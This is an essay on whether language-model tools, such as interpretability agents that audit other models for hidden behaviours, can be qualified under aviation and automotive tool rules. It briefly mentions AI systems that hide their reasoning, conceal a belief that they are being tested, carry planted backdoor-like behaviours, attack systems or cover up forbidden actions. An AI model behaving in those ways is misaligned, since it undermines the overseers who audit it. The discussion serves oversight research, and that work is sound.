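# Non-determinism and repeatability in the qualification of language-model tools

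## Tool qualification and the case against language-model tools

In tool qualification, engineers show that they can trust a software tool enough to use its output without verifying it separately. Tools are qualified in industries such as aviation and car making, where a software fault can kill people and someone outside the project wants evidence for each step of the work. Engineers in these industries use tools to check code against a standard, run tests, and measure how much of a program the tests exercise. Tools built on large language models can now do related work, and some inspect other AI models for hidden behaviour. However, such a tool can give different answers to the same question. The qualification rules rely on a fixed version of a program and behaviour that an assessor can reproduce, so it is far from obvious that a language-model tool could be qualified under them.

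### What qualification is for

A tool usually replaces a check that people used to make. Suppose a team's coding standard forbids certain constructions, and a program now looks for them in place of reviewers who read every file. If the program misses one, no reviewer will catch it, so someone has to show that the program deserves as much confidence as the reviewers did. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2003) repeated this principle in an order to its certification staff, which requires a tool to give at least as much confidence as the process it eliminates, reduces or automates. Nobody has to prove that the tool is perfect, since human reviewers miss things too.

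Under the same order, a tool needs qualification only if the answer to three questions is yes. Can the tool insert an error into the product, or fail to detect one already there? Will its output go unconfirmed by any other verification activity? Does the team use that output to meet or replace an objective in the software standard? The second question explains why aerospace projects typically leave their compilers unqualified, even though a faulty compiler could do great damage. The team tests the compiled program anyway, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the American and European standards bodies.

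How much evidence a tool needs depends on the harm it can do. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, while a verification tool can only fail to detect one. The FAA set less demanding requirements for verification tools because an error reaches the aircraft only if the development process introduces it and the tool then misses it. A tool that engineers use for verification does not always count as a verification tool. The FAA's order describes one that adds measuring code to a program for testing and removes it afterwards. Because this tool could alter the program in the process, it does not count as a verification tool if nobody checks the result.

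The current aviation scheme is based on DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, and DO-330, its companion on tools, both from December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises them as an acceptable way to show compliance with the regulations, though not the only one. DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software. Criterion 3 covers ordinary verification tools, where the team claims credit only for the check that the tool automates. Criterion 2 covers verification tools whose results the team also uses to justify dropping or reducing some other activity. Rapita Systems, a tool vendor, gives the example of a team that tests a design model and uses those tests to justify less verification of the code generated from it. The criterion and the software's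 own level, from A (a failure would be catastrophic) to D (a failure would be minor), determine which of five tool qualification levels, or TQLs, applies. TQL-1 is the most demanding. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a talk by an engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, sets out the combinations. A criterion 1 tool needs TQL-1 for level A software, TQL-2 for level B, TQL-3 for level C and TQL-4 for level D. A criterion 2 tool needs TQL-4 for levels A and B, and TQL-5 for levels C and D. A criterion 3 tool needs TQL-5 at every software level.

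Most tools fall at TQL-5, which demands less than an outsider may expect. The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 14 objectives at TQL-5 against 76 at TQL-1, and notes that TQL-5 requires no documents on the tool's development. The assessor treats the tool as a black box. The user must supply tool operational requirements, which state what the tool must do, how people use it and in what environment, along with test cases showing that the tool meets them. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon 2013), a guide to the then new document, adds that the user must validate the requirements by checking that they are complete and relevant for the credit claimed, and must run the tool in its operational environment. Cofer told researchers in formal methods, who prove properties of software mathematically, that the qualification requirements they imagined for their tools did not match the actual ones.

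Car makers work under ISO 26262, whose part 8 covers confidence in software tools. Iskande explains the procedure in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices. The team first rates the tool's impact as TI1 if it can argue that a malfunction could not introduce or hide an error, and as TI2 otherwise. It then rates its confidence that it would prevent or detect a malfunction as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or lower (TD3). Together, the two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The team must qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, and can rely on a record of earlier use in comparable conditions, an evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool, validation by testing, or proof that the supplier developed it to a safety standard. The appropriate method depends on the confidence level and on how dangerous a failure of the car's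 system would be.

### What an interpretability agent does

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what goes on inside a neural network. An interpretability agent is a language model that uses tools to investigate another model's internals or behaviour and then reports what it finds. Its scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that turn the language model into an agent, and the subject model is the model the agent investigates.

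Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one and described its working cycle. Their agent explains what single components of a model do and does not hunt for hidden behaviours, but an auditing agent can proceed in the same way. A researcher picks a task, for example completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and lists the components of the subject model that take part in it. The scaffold then hands the agent, which runs on the model Claude Opus 4.1, some first measurements on ten prompts. From there the agent works in rounds:

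1. It analyses the results of the previous round's experiments.
2. It writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses the next experiments and gives a reason for each. A separate program runs them and returns the results.

In activation patching, one of the available experiments, the program runs the subject model on one prompt, replaces a component's output with the value it produced on a different prompt, and measures how the model's answer changes. If the model was about to answer "Mary" and no longer does, the component contributed to that answer. Another experiment, the logit lens, converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into a ranking of possible next words, which gives a rough picture of the model's likely answer before it has finished computing. The investigation ends when the agent gives a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. The output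 is a short description of what the component does, with a summary of the main evidence. Haklay and colleagues counted an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

Each round starts from text that the language model wrote in the previous round, so a different hypothesis early on leads to different experiments and possibly a different final description. A conventional code checker does not vary in this way because it applies the same list of rules to every file.

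One reason to use such a report as evidence that a model is safe is growing doubt about how long the easier method, reading what the model writes, including its written reasoning, will suffice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on the work of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A problem that never appears in the text can be found only in the model's internals or in its behavior after release. Investigators also want to know why a model misbehaved. After incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, the answer often depended on what the model was internally representing at the time.

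Interpretability is already used in release decisions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate another model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic used the method in its pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers also found that agents with the method did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish.

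As of December 2026, Lindsey describes a team that has moved from trying to fully explain neural networks to work that can help safety within about 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Interpretability evidence therefore has a supporting role for now, but that role does not by itself answer the FAA's question about confirmation. An agent's report that the inspected model has no problem of the kind it looked for may be filed with a dozen other test results, none of which has confirmed it.

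### Repeatability, reproducibility and correctness

People who call a language-model tool unreliable can mean several things, and metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for them. In the International Vocabulary of Metrology, repeatability is the agreement between measurements that the same operator makes with the same procedure and instrument, in the same place, over a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement between measurements when the place, the operator or the instrument changes. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, which neither repeatability nor reproducibility measures.

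A bathroom scale illustrates the difference between repeatability, reproducibility and correctness. Someone who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and reads 72 kg each time, so the scale is repeatable but wrong. On carpet it reads 66 kg, so its results are not reproducible either, because the floor should not affect the reading. A second scale reads between 69.8 and 70.2 kg on any floor, which makes it less repeatable than the first but much closer to correct.

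For a language-model tool, repeatability means agreement between results when someone uses the same tool, version, settings and input again. Reproducibility means agreement when something changes that should not affect the result, such as the operator, the machine or the wording of the prompt. Correctness replaces accuracy because the agent's main output is a verdict, not a quantity, and a verdict either matches the facts about the subject model or does not. The free text around the verdict is harder to handle because two reports can describe the same behaviour in quite different words, and somebody has to decide whether they agree.

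### One agent, one verdict

Suppose a developer has an interpretability agent examine a language model before releasing it. The agent can prompt the model, read its internal activity and run experiments on it, but cannot change it permanently. The agent then either describes a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever the prompt names a certain customer, or gives a clean verdict.

Before relying on the agent, the developer tries it on models for which the answer is known. Some are model organisms, models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known behaviour so that they can test whether an inspection method finds it. Others are unmodified control models. The possible outcomes are these:

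| Subject model | Agent's report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model organism | Describes the planted behaviour | Correct |
| Model organism | Describes some other behaviour | Wrong, though not a miss |
| Model organism | Clean verdict | Miss |
| Control | Clean verdict | Correct |
| Control | Describes a hidden behaviour | False alarm |

The miss rate is the share of cases with a real problem in which the tool reports none. It matters most for a release decision, because a false alarm leads to an investigation, while a miss can put a harmful model into use. The developer knows that nobody planted a behaviour in the control models, but a model can pick up unusual behaviours in ordinary training, so an occasional apparent false alarm may be a real problem that the tool has found.

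Planted behaviours are artificial, but the tester knows the right answer and can keep it unpublished. Explanations published by human experts, which Haklay and colleagues first used to score their agent, are a less reliable standard. In one case the agent declined to confirm earlier researchers' description of a component as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so the label itself was doubtful. They also found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published findings on at least one task. If it had, its agreement with the experts is weak evidence that the agent can investigate.

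If the developer releases the model because of a clean verdict that nobody else confirms, and the verdict replaces a required check, the answer to all three of the FAA's questions about this agent is yes. The agent is a verification tool because it does not change the subject model. If the developer claims credit only for the search, the agent falls under criterion 3 and so at TQL-5, which does not require an explanation of how the language model inside it came to work as it does, something its makers could not provide. But if the developer also uses the clean verdict to justify less human testing or less monitoring after release, criterion 2 applies. For software at levels A and B, that means TQL-4, which, as Pothon explains, calls for requirements that describe every function of the tool, along with detail about its architecture. It is hard to see how anyone would write requirements that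 complete for a large neural network. For tools with deficient documents, Pothon's fallback is to claim less credit and qualify at TQL-5.

All this is an analogy, but DO-330 allows for use outside aviation, provided that each field states that the document applies, defines its own criteria and says which level follows from them. A field of AI auditing would have to do the same, and it might not want to copy aviation's leniency towards verification tools. The FAA could assume that an error would get through only after two separate failures, because airborne software comes out of a controlled process of requirements, reviews and tests. Developers do not specify a language model's behaviours one by one before training it, so unwanted behaviours may be common from the start, and more then depends on the tool that looks for them.

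### The objection

The case against qualifying such an agent is short:

1. Engineers can qualify a tool only in a fixed version.
2. Engineers can qualify a tool only if its behaviour is reproducible.
3. Language-model tools have neither a fixed version nor reproducible behaviour.
4. Therefore engineers cannot qualify language-model tools.

"Reproducible" has its everyday sense here. In metrology terms, the requirement is at least repeatability, and also reproducibility if one team's evidence must hold when another team uses the tool.

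The aviation documents firmly support the requirement of a fixed version. In its 2003 order, the FAA told applicants to keep qualified tools under configuration management, which means recording which version they use and controlling every change to it. It also told them to analyse the impact of every change to a tool after qualification. In its 2017 circular, the FAA extended this analysis to changes in the tool's operational environment. For an older verification tool, it called for fresh verification or requalification after either kind of change. The reason is that tests show how the tested version behaves, and a new version may behave differently.

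The requirement of reproducible behaviour rests on the rule that only deterministic tools may be qualified. The 2003 order took this rule from the standard of the time. On the strict reading, "deterministic" means that the same input in the same environment always gives exactly the same output. The order also allowed a looser reading for some tools, under which the output may vary as long as every variation is correct.

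Many people use a language model through its maker's servers, and the maker can change or withdraw the model. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. Haklay and colleagues write that the outputs of autonomous interpretability systems "can vary substantially across runs". They ran their analysis of each component three times and reported averages.

The argument is valid, so anyone who objects to it must either deny a premise or show that the conclusion is harmless. Each proposed remedy takes one of these two approaches.

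- **Freezing the tool.** Engineers who archive a copy of the model together with its scaffold and settings deny the part of premise 3 about versions. They hold that a language-model tool can have a fixed version if its users take the trouble to keep one.
- **Pinned seeds.** A pinned seed is a fixed starting value for the random number generator, so that sampling makes the same choices each time. Engineers who pin seeds, and control the computer's arithmetic as well, deny the part of premise 3 about reproducible behaviour.
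- **Ensembles.** Engineers who run the agent many times, or run agents built on different models, and then combine the verdicts deny the same part of premise 3. They accept that single runs differ and expect the combined verdict to be stable.
- **Correctness-based determinism.** Those who favour the looser reading of the rule deny premise 2. On their view the output may vary, provided every possible variation can be shown to be correct.
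- **Statistical acceptance criteria.** These too amount to a denial of premise 2. The developer would show from tests on model organisms and controls that the miss rate lies below a stated limit, and would not have to show that any two runs agree.
- **Checking each output.** Engineers who verify every report independently can grant all three premises and the conclusion. The answer to the FAA's question about confirmation changes, and the agent no longer needs qualification.

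## What "deterministic" means in tool-qualification rules

The requirement that a tool behave reproducibly comes from DO-178B, the airborne software standard published by the American standards body RTCA in December 1992. Under DO-178B, engineers could qualify only deterministic tools, meaning tools that produce the same output for the same input data in the same environment. The FAA noted in its 2003 order that this restriction covered verification tools as well as tools that generate code. Verification tools were exempt from many other requirements, such as tests under abnormal conditions.

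The definition concerns only a tool's output. A code generator may take an hour on one run and a few minutes on the next, as long as it generates the same code. An interpretability agent could try different hypotheses and experiments in each run if its final report were always the same. The output also doesn't have to be correct, so a code checker that reports "no violations" for every file is deterministic.

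Determinism still matters to an assessor because it makes each test result stronger evidence. A deterministic tool that passes or fails a test will do the same again in the same environment, so engineers can find the cause of a failure or at least record the limitation. If the output varies, a single pass shows only that the tool can give the right answer. This is a serious problem for verification tools, because their qualification depends almost entirely on such tests.

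### The FAA's correctness-based reading

By 2003 the FAA thought that people often read the clause too restrictively, as requiring that the same apparent input always lead to exactly the same output. In paragraph 9-6d of its order, it gave a reading it considered more accurate, on which what matters is whether someone can determine that the output is correct. If an applicant can show that every possible variation of the output for a given input is correct, the tool counts as deterministic for the purposes of qualification.

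The FAA allows this reading only if the variation is beyond the user's control and does not harm the intended use of the output, and the applicant must present the case for correctness. Tools that affect the final executable image, the program that goes into the aircraft, stay under the strict reading. The FAA gave no reason for this exception, but a plausible one is that tests of one executable provide weaker evidence about another that differs from it.

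The FAA's example is a tool in which the user draws diagrams. The tool stores the meaning of the diagrams in data tables, and its output depends partly on the order of the table entries, which the user does not control. Two engineers could therefore draw the same diagram and get different output. Nobody could qualify the tool under the strict reading, but qualification may be possible under the FAA's, because engineers can establish that the output is correct whatever the order.

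A table with ten entries has 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to test one by one. But if engineers can show that the order never changes the meaning of the output, that one argument covers every order. The FAA called the result "a bounded problem".

The word "apparent" also matters, because the two engineers gave the tool the same diagram but the tables underneath were different inputs to the rest of the program. If the user could see and fix the order, the tool might satisfy even the strict reading. A language model's random seed is a similar hidden input, although fixing it does not remove every source of variation.

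Symbols make the difference between the readings easier to see. For an input *x* in an environment *e*, let R(*x*, *e*) be the set of outputs the tool could produce, and let C(*x*) be the set of correct outputs.

- **Strict determinism:** R(*x*, *e*) has exactly one member.
- **Correctness-based determinism:** every member of R(*x*, *e*) is also a member of C(*x*).

Neither condition implies the other. The checker that always reports "no violations" meets only the first, and the diagram tool meets only the second. Calling the FAA's reading the looser one is therefore a little misleading, because although it tolerates more variation, it excludes a tool that gives the same wrong answer every time.

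A tool with known gaps can still qualify. The FAA suggested that the tool operational requirements include an analysis of what the tool will not do and what is needed to make up for it, such as extra items on a reviewer's checklist. For example, a code checker that never examines a certain construction can qualify if reviewers examine that construction themselves, because its output is correct for what it claims to check.

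### The objections to both readings

Researchers who surveyed the aviation industry between 2002 and 2004 found much confusion about what determinism meant. Companies criticised the determinism requirement because they did not know how to show that a tool met it, and most applicants admitted that they did not usually raise the issue. The surveys were small. In 2002, 28 people answered a questionnaire at an FAA conference, and a follow-up sent to more than 700 people drew only 14 more responses. The researchers were also mainly interested in development tools such as code generators, whose errors can go straight into the aircraft.

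Determinism is plausibly hard to prove for a tool on an ordinary workstation, because the tool calls operating-system routines and shares the machine with other programs. To prove that neither can ever change the output, engineers would have to analyse the operating system as well as the tool.

Tool vendors offered weaker evidence. One explained that its tool sorts the blocks of a model by name before it generates code, so the code does not depend on how the user built the model. This is a good design argument, and the sorting removes the kind of variation in the FAA's example. But as proof, the vendor cited more than 6,000 models from past work, which had tested the tool only implicitly. Another vendor relied on non-regression tests, in which engineers rerun old inputs and compare the results with stored ones. Such tests can reveal variation but cannot rule it out. If a tool departs from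 its usual output in one run out of 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that 100 repeat runs will all agree.

The researchers rejected the FAA's reading. They argued that a tool transforms inputs into outputs and that a mathematical function never assigns two outputs to one input, so they worked with the strict definition. They proposed a bijection, in which every output also corresponds to exactly one input, as the purest form of determinism, but accepted that a code generator might produce the same code from two different inputs. A bijection is too much to require of a verification tool. Any working code checker reports "no violations" for thousands of clean files, and nobody would call it non-deterministic for that reason.

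The argument from functions is also less decisive than it looks, because it depends on what counts as the output. The researchers recognised this problem. Suppose a code generator, given the same input twice, produces two different source files that behave identically when run. The tool has produced two outputs if the output is the source code, but only one if it is the behaviour. The same question arises for an interpretability agent, whose output could be the text of its report or the finding the text expresses.

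The researchers suggested replacing determinism with predictability, a term that some in the industry already used. They hoped that engineers could measure a tool's predictability, since they could not measure its determinism. The researchers left the question of how much predictability is enough to future guidelines. Their suggestion suits a language-model tool better than either reading of the clause, because a developer can measure the tool's miss rate.

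### What applies now

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) replaced the order that contained the agency's paragraph on determinism and deleted chapters 5 to 16, including the chapter on tools. The FAA explained that the topics of these chapters had either been removed or were now covered by two advisory circulars, AC 20-115D and AC 00-69. AC 20-115D (2017) does not mention determinism, and the FAA did not say what happened to that paragraph in particular. Its stated aim was to remove duplication and conflict, so the deletion does not show that it had come to think the paragraph's reading of the term was wrong.

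DO-178B is still in use. In its 2017 circular, the FAA let companies with established DO-178B processes keep them for new software, including for tool qualification. One condition is that the company make no significant change to its software processes or development environment. A company that starts using a language model for part of its verification might struggle to meet that condition. However, the FAA also let companies that modify older software approved under DO-178B qualify new tools by their DO-178B processes. The 1992 clause would apply to a language-model tool in such a project without the FAA's paragraph to soften it.

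It is harder to establish whether the clause remains under DO-178C, because RTCA sells the standard and its companion, DO-330, and the free guides do not settle the question. The tool-qualification table in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a list of changes for the agency's engineers, records the new criteria and the move to DO-330 but does not mention determinism. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, gives two reasons for rewriting the section on tools, neither of them about determinism: the old names for the types of tool could mislead people about what a tool did, and objectives meant for airborne software did not always make sense for a tool.

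The committee is unlikely to have tightened the rule, given its aims. Pothon reports that it wanted to bring guidance from FAA orders and similar papers into the new documents "without raising the bar". *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) adds that for TQL-5, the level of most verification tools, the intent was to keep the earlier level of rigour. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) likewise describes DO-178C as an update to DO-178B, not a substantial revision. An assessor will probably ask about determinism, and an applicant could still answer with the FAA's 2003 reading, though it is no longer current FAA guidance. European applicants face the same question, since EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* refers them to the same standards under their European numbers.

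Determinism seems to be less prominent outside aviation. The ISO 26262 procedure for cars classifies a tool by what a malfunction could do and how likely the team is to prevent or detect it. A tool that errs intermittently may get a worse rating on the second point, because its malfunctions are harder to catch. If the team then qualifies the tool by testing, it has to decide how many runs are enough. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, also classifies tools by the effect their errors could have. It requires documentation that clearly defines a tool's behaviour. That documentation can define a range of acceptable behaviour, though one could also read the requirement as a demand for determinism. These are also paid standards, and a team would need to check the exact clauses before relying on this comparison.

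Aviation's work on machine learning offers limited help because it has concentrated on systems in the aircraft. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, concerns aeronautical products that contain AI rather than tools that inspect software on the ground. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, explains that a frozen machine-learning model, one that no longer learns, may be deterministic on suitable hardware, and that the first certification efforts focus on such models. But a frozen language model that chooses its words partly at random can still give different answers to the same input.

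### A draft rule that excludes language models by name

In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a much blunter rule for companies that make medicines, in a draft Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. The draft covers AI models that do not learn during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, companies should not use models with probabilistic outputs in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft explicitly applies the same restriction to generative AI and large language models. Companies may use them in non-critical applications if qualified staff are responsible for ensuring that the outputs are suitable.

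Because the draft names language models, it would exclude an agent containing one even if the agent produced exactly the same report every time and the ban on probabilistic outputs no longer applied. The draft also requires identical outputs and has no equivalent of the FAA's correctness-based reading, so two correct reports in different words would count against a tool.

A rule like this is easy to enforce because inspectors do not have to judge any statistics. But it would exclude a language-model tool even if the tool found more faults than a competing deterministic program. The European Medicines Agency held a workshop on the draft in June and July 2026, and the final wording may differ. The annex would bind makers of medicines, not auditors of AI models, but regulators in other fields could copy its approach.

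### Both readings applied to the agent

Suppose the subject model writes insecure code whenever the prompt names a certain customer. The developer runs the interpretability agent on it twice, with the same version and settings. The table shows whether each pair of results is compatible with each of the two readings.

| Results of the two runs | Strict determinism | Correctness-based determinism |
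|---|---|---|
| The same true report, word for word | Compatible | Compatible |
| Two differently worded reports of the true finding | Not compatible | Compatible |
| One true report and one clean verdict | Not compatible | Not compatible |
| Two identical clean verdicts | Compatible | Not compatible |

Two runs can show that a tool is not deterministic under a given reading, but they cannot show that it is, because both readings apply to every output the tool could produce.

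Differences in wording are the easier problem. One report might say that the model leaves out input checks in code for this customer, and another that its code for this customer lets attackers insert database commands. If both are true and both lead the developer to the same investigation, the variation does not harm the intended use. But the FAA requires a case that covers all possible variations. For the diagram tool, engineers could show that the order of the entries never affected the meaning. Nothing inside a language model guarantees that a reworded report keeps its meaning, so no single argument like this covers every report the agent might write.

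The developer can reduce the problem by narrowing the official output. The agent could fill in a form with a verdict, a category of behaviour and the trigger, and the developer could treat the free text as a comment. There would then be few possible outputs, and people could check in advance what each would mean. This is the old question about source code and behaviour, which the developer can settle here in the tool operational requirements.

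Narrowing the output does not resolve opposite verdicts. If one run describes the insecure code and the other gives a clean verdict, one of them is wrong about the subject model. Under the correctness-based reading, the tool fails even if only one output in 100 runs is wrong.

The FAA also required that the variation not harm the intended use, and the developer uses the agent to decide whether to release the model. If a clean verdict meant only "this run found no problem", the two runs would no longer contradict each other, because the verdict would be true even of a model that has a problem. But it would be a poor basis for the release decision unless the developer also knew how often such runs miss something. A code checker's recorded gap is different because reviewers can use it to see where to look.

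Incomplete reports fall between these cases. Suppose the subject model has two hidden behaviours and each run finds a different one. Both reports are true, and both are correct if the agent is required only to report at least one problem whenever there is one, but they are incorrect if it must report every problem. Either report would stop the release, but a developer who fixed only the behaviour in the first report might then release a model with the second. The requirements therefore need to specify, before anyone tests the agent, whether it must report every problem.

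All of these judgements assume that somebody knows the truth about the subject model. The developer of a model organism does, but for a model about to be released, checking whether a report is correct may be as hard as the original investigation.

### The comparison with human analysts

Supporters of language-model tools can object that these rules set a stricter standard for the agent than for the analysts it would replace. Two analysts may disagree about the same model, and one analyst's verdict may change from one month to the next. DO-178B required confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the replaced process, and a process carried out by people is not deterministic.

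The history of the rules partly supports this objection. The FAA wrote in 2003 that many people thought verification tools could be more reliable than humans at some tasks, if the tools were shown to work correctly. It said the provisions for verification tools were meant to encourage the use of such tools. Pothon reports the same motive behind DO-330, whose committee wanted more use of tools, provided they were at least as dependable as the manual processes they replaced.

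The objection is convincing as a criticism of strict determinism. In a made-up example with 100 model organisms, a conventional program misses the same 20 every time, and human analysts miss 20 on average. The agent misses 10 on average, but which ones it misses changes from run to run. Under strict determinism, the program qualifies and the agent doesn't, even though the agent misses half as many. The program does have an advantage if its 20 misses have something in common, because the developer can then assign people to cover that gap, whereas nobody knows in advance which models the agent will miss.

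The objection is weaker as a case for qualifying the agent. DO-178B required determinism separately, so a tool that matched human performance still had to be deterministic. Equivalent confidence also takes more than an equal miss rate. Companies manage human variation with training, checklists and second reviewers, and two people with different backgrounds will probably not overlook all the same things, whereas copies of one language model may well do so. Aviation engineers at a 2004 forum similarly worried that widespread use of the same tool could lead to common-mode errors, in which one flaw defeats several checks at once. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several verification filters to catch errors. An agent that varies about as much as a human analyst may be acceptable as one of several filters, but much less so as the only one.

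The comparison also requires a measure of human performance. Under draft Annex 22, a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the company has to know that performance first. An AI developer may not know it, because searching large models for hidden behaviours is new and the developer may have no established human process with a measured miss rate. If analysts miss most hidden behaviours, an agent can easily be "at least equivalent" to them and still be a poor basis for releasing a model.

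A developer could obtain the figure by having analysts and the agent examine the same model organisms without seeing each other's reports. Aviation has precedents for gathering evidence while a tool is in use. The FAA accepted a trial period as evidence that a tool meets its operational requirements. Pothon describes a related route under DO-330, in which a company first qualifies a tool for limited credit and records its use. If some other verification activity never detects errors during that use, the company can propose to drop the activity and claim more credit for the tool. For an interpretability agent, such a record would be ambiguous, because the human analysts may have found nothing further either because the agent had found everything or because they missed the same problems.

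## What counts as a fixed version of a language-model tool

Engineers qualify one version of a tool, in one environment, for one use. In its 2003 order, the FAA told applicants to qualify a tool only for a specific system and to state that intention in their certification plan. The tool operational requirements had to name the operating system and any special hardware, such as a particular processor. A company could reuse the qualification data in a later project only if it used the same version of the tool exactly as the FAA had approved. Test results for one version are evidence about another only if someone can explain why the difference does not matter.

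The FAA also asked applicants to ensure that the features they did not use had no adverse effect on the ones they did. Applicants can do this for a code checker with a menu of options. But a language model can also translate letters and write poems, and nobody can cleanly separate those abilities from the ones an interpretability agent needs. An applicant would have to use tests of the whole agent to argue that the unused abilities do not adversely affect the others.

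### When the tool changes

The FAA required a change impact analysis that covered the effect on the product and on any other tools the change influenced. In a separate chapter on airborne software, the FAA described how engineers do such an analysis. They trace the change through the requirements, design and code, work out which tests to rerun, and consider changes to the software's environment, such as a new compiler version or a different processor.

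Tracing the effects of a change works well for conventional tools. If a supplier rewrites a code checker's rule about unused variables, engineers can find the functions that the rule affects, then rerun the tests for that rule and a sample of the others. But if a supplier retrains a language model, no part of the network corresponds to a single rule, so every earlier test result is in doubt. The scaffold is ordinary software, so engineers can trace the effects of a change to its log files, but they cannot trace the effects of a change to the text it passes to the model.

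### A configuration record for the agent

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in its software engineering handbook, recommends version control for all parts of an AI system, including models, prompts, guardrails, tool definitions, evaluation material and third-party dependencies. The table uses invented values to show how a developer might fill in a version record for the interpretability agent. Full requalification means repeating every test on model organisms and controls. Regression tests mean rerunning a stored selection and comparing the results with earlier ones. The FAA did not classify changes of this kind, so the last column is a proposal.

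| Item | Entry in the record | How a change can alter the result | Response to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers the model learned in training) | Archived copy of an open-weight model, with checksum | Every hypothesis and verdict depends on them | Full requalification |
| Tokenizer (splits text into the units the model reads) | File archived with the weights | The model receives different input | Full requalification |
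| System prompt (standing instructions) | Version 14 | The agent may stop earlier or set a different threshold for reporting | Full requalification |
| Scaffold code | Release 3.2 | The agent may see less of its earlier work | Full requalification if the model's input or the stopping rule changes, otherwise regression tests |
| Tools | Activation patching 2.1, logit lens 1.4 | New experiments become possible, or measurements change | Full requalification for an added or removed tool, regression tests for a repair |
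| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 40 tool calls | The agent chooses its words more or less randomly, or investigates for longer | Full requalification |
| Inference software (runs the model) | Version 5.0, stored with all its libraries | It may calculate or select the next word differently | Regression tests |
| Numerical precision | 16 bits | Rounding can decide between two nearly equal words | Full requalification if lower, regression tests if higher |
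| Hardware | Eight graphics processors of one type | Other chips may round differently | Regression tests |
| Parts trained for each subject model | Training code, data, settings and seed | The agent sees the subject model's internals in different terms | Full requalification for a new training method, regression tests for each newly trained part |
| Approved use | Search for hidden behaviours in one family of models, criterion 3 credit only | Past tests may not apply | Full requalification |

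If a regression test gives an unexpected result, the developer has to fully requalify the tool. Random sampling and rounding can make the output vary even when the software is frozen, so the developer also needs a rule for which differences count as unexpected.

It may seem excessive to repeat every test because of one new sentence in a prompt, but Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the company traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes around the model. Neither the weights nor the service that runs the model was at fault:

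- Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before answering. Users found the agent less intelligent, and the company reversed the change about a month later.
- A bug deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn, when it should have done so once after an hour's inactivity. The agent kept working but increasingly forgot why it was doing what it did. An interpretability agent chooses each experiment on the basis of earlier hypotheses, so the same bug could ruin an investigation.
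- A new line in the system prompt told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later included one on which two models scored 3% lower.

The deletion bug also got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test. A small set of regression tests can therefore miss a harmful change. Developers who rely on such a set should choose cases that the agent only just gets right, because a slight decline will show up there first.

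Some interpretability tools contain a second language model that puts a network's features into words, and the record has to include that model too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed this explainer model and found that the scores of individual features changed. The choice of example texts mattered even more. For three of the four scoring methods, the ten best-scoring features from two random draws of texts overlapped about as much as expected by chance. A record that named the explainer but not the texts would therefore omit much of what determined the result.

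### Open weights and hosted models

A developer who has the model's weights can complete every row. They can archive the model and its software together, keep spare hardware, and run the same version for as long as the machines last. An AI company that builds the agent on one of its own models can do the same.

An auditor who reaches the model through a provider's interface controls only the prompt, the scaffold and the tools. The model's name may not identify a fixed version. Google Cloud offers "auto-updated" names for its Gemini models, which always point to the latest stable version. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* never to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, this has applied to names without a date, such as claude-opus-4-6. For some earlier models, a name without a date pointed to the most recent snapshot,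 so an undated name in an audit record may or may not identify a fixed version.

The promise does not cover everything around the weights. Anthropic warns that it can change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and that such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour under the same ID. A stricter classifier could matter a good deal to an agent that looks for insecure code, because some of the agent's requests may resemble an attacker's. If the classifier blocked them, the agent would run fewer experiments. Auditors also cannot always fix the sampling settings. *Model deprecations* records that Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the October 2026 version of its interface.

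Serving changes are not always minor. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults degraded the responses of several Claude models. The software news site InfoQ (2025) summarised Anthropic's account of them:

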